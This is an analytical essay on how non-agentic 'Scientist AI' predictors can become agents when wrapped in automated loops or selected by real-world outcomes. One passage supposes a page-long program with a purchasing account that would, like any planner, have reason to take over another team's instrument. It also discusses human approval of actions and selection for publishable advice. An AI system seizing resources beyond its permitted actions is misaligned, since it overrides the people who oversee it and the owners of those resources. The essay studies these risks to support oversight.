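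Suppose the biologist asks a neutral Predictor how informative each gene reading would be, sees that she needs both, and has a robot take them. The Predictor does not compare sequences of readings and the robot only follows instructions, but the three together carry out a two-step plan. They also have a goal, because she will keep returning to her question after setbacks. The 2026 paper accepts more generally that a system can be agentic even if the Predictor inside it is not.

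The goal in this case is hers. The robot stops if she loses interest, and if she changes the question, the Predictor works equally well for the new one. Her colleagues can ask what she is trying to do and object to it. Laboratories have always worked like this, and she is still in charge when she has a better source of predictions.

Now suppose she replaces herself with a program that has a purchasing account. The program has the Predictor estimate how much every available action would advance genetics over the next year, carries out the best one, adds the result to the next question, and repeats. No part hides anything. The Predictor has no stake in its answers, the robot only carries out instructions, and the new program is a page long. Yet the loop now has a broad objective, a long horizon and a wide choice of actions, so it would have the same reason as any other planner to take over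 another team's instrument.

One advantage of this version over a goal buried in a neural network is that an inspector can read the objective and horizon in the code, and can narrow the objective or shorten the horizon. But she can't tell from the code which actions the system will choose, because that depends on the Predictor's answers to questions nobody has asked yet. She would also have to check the list of permitted actions, or have a person approve each choice before the robot carries it out.

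The 2025 paper says that asking Scientist AI repeated questions and returning observations to it would turn it into an agent. But the paper's own research cycle also returns every result to the system, so feedback alone doesn't make the difference. In that cycle, the system is asked which experiment would distinguish the theories, and a person decides whether to run it. If the system were instead asked what should be done to reach a goal, and no person decided whether to act on the answer, the research cycle would become the agent that the paper warns about.

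A loop could also acquire a goal that nobody wrote down. Suppose a laboratory trains ten versions of its Predictor every three months and keeps the one whose advice led to the most published discoveries. No version received a reward during training, but the laboratory is selecting for effects in the world, including any tendency to recommend research that is easy to publish. This selection is slow because choosing one version out of ten conveys at most 3.3 bits, or about 27 bits over two years, far less than training on thousands of rewarded tasks could convey. Bengio and colleagues forbid this kind of selection during training and require developers to compare versions only on data already collected. A laboratory would have to follow the same rule when deciding which version to keep using.
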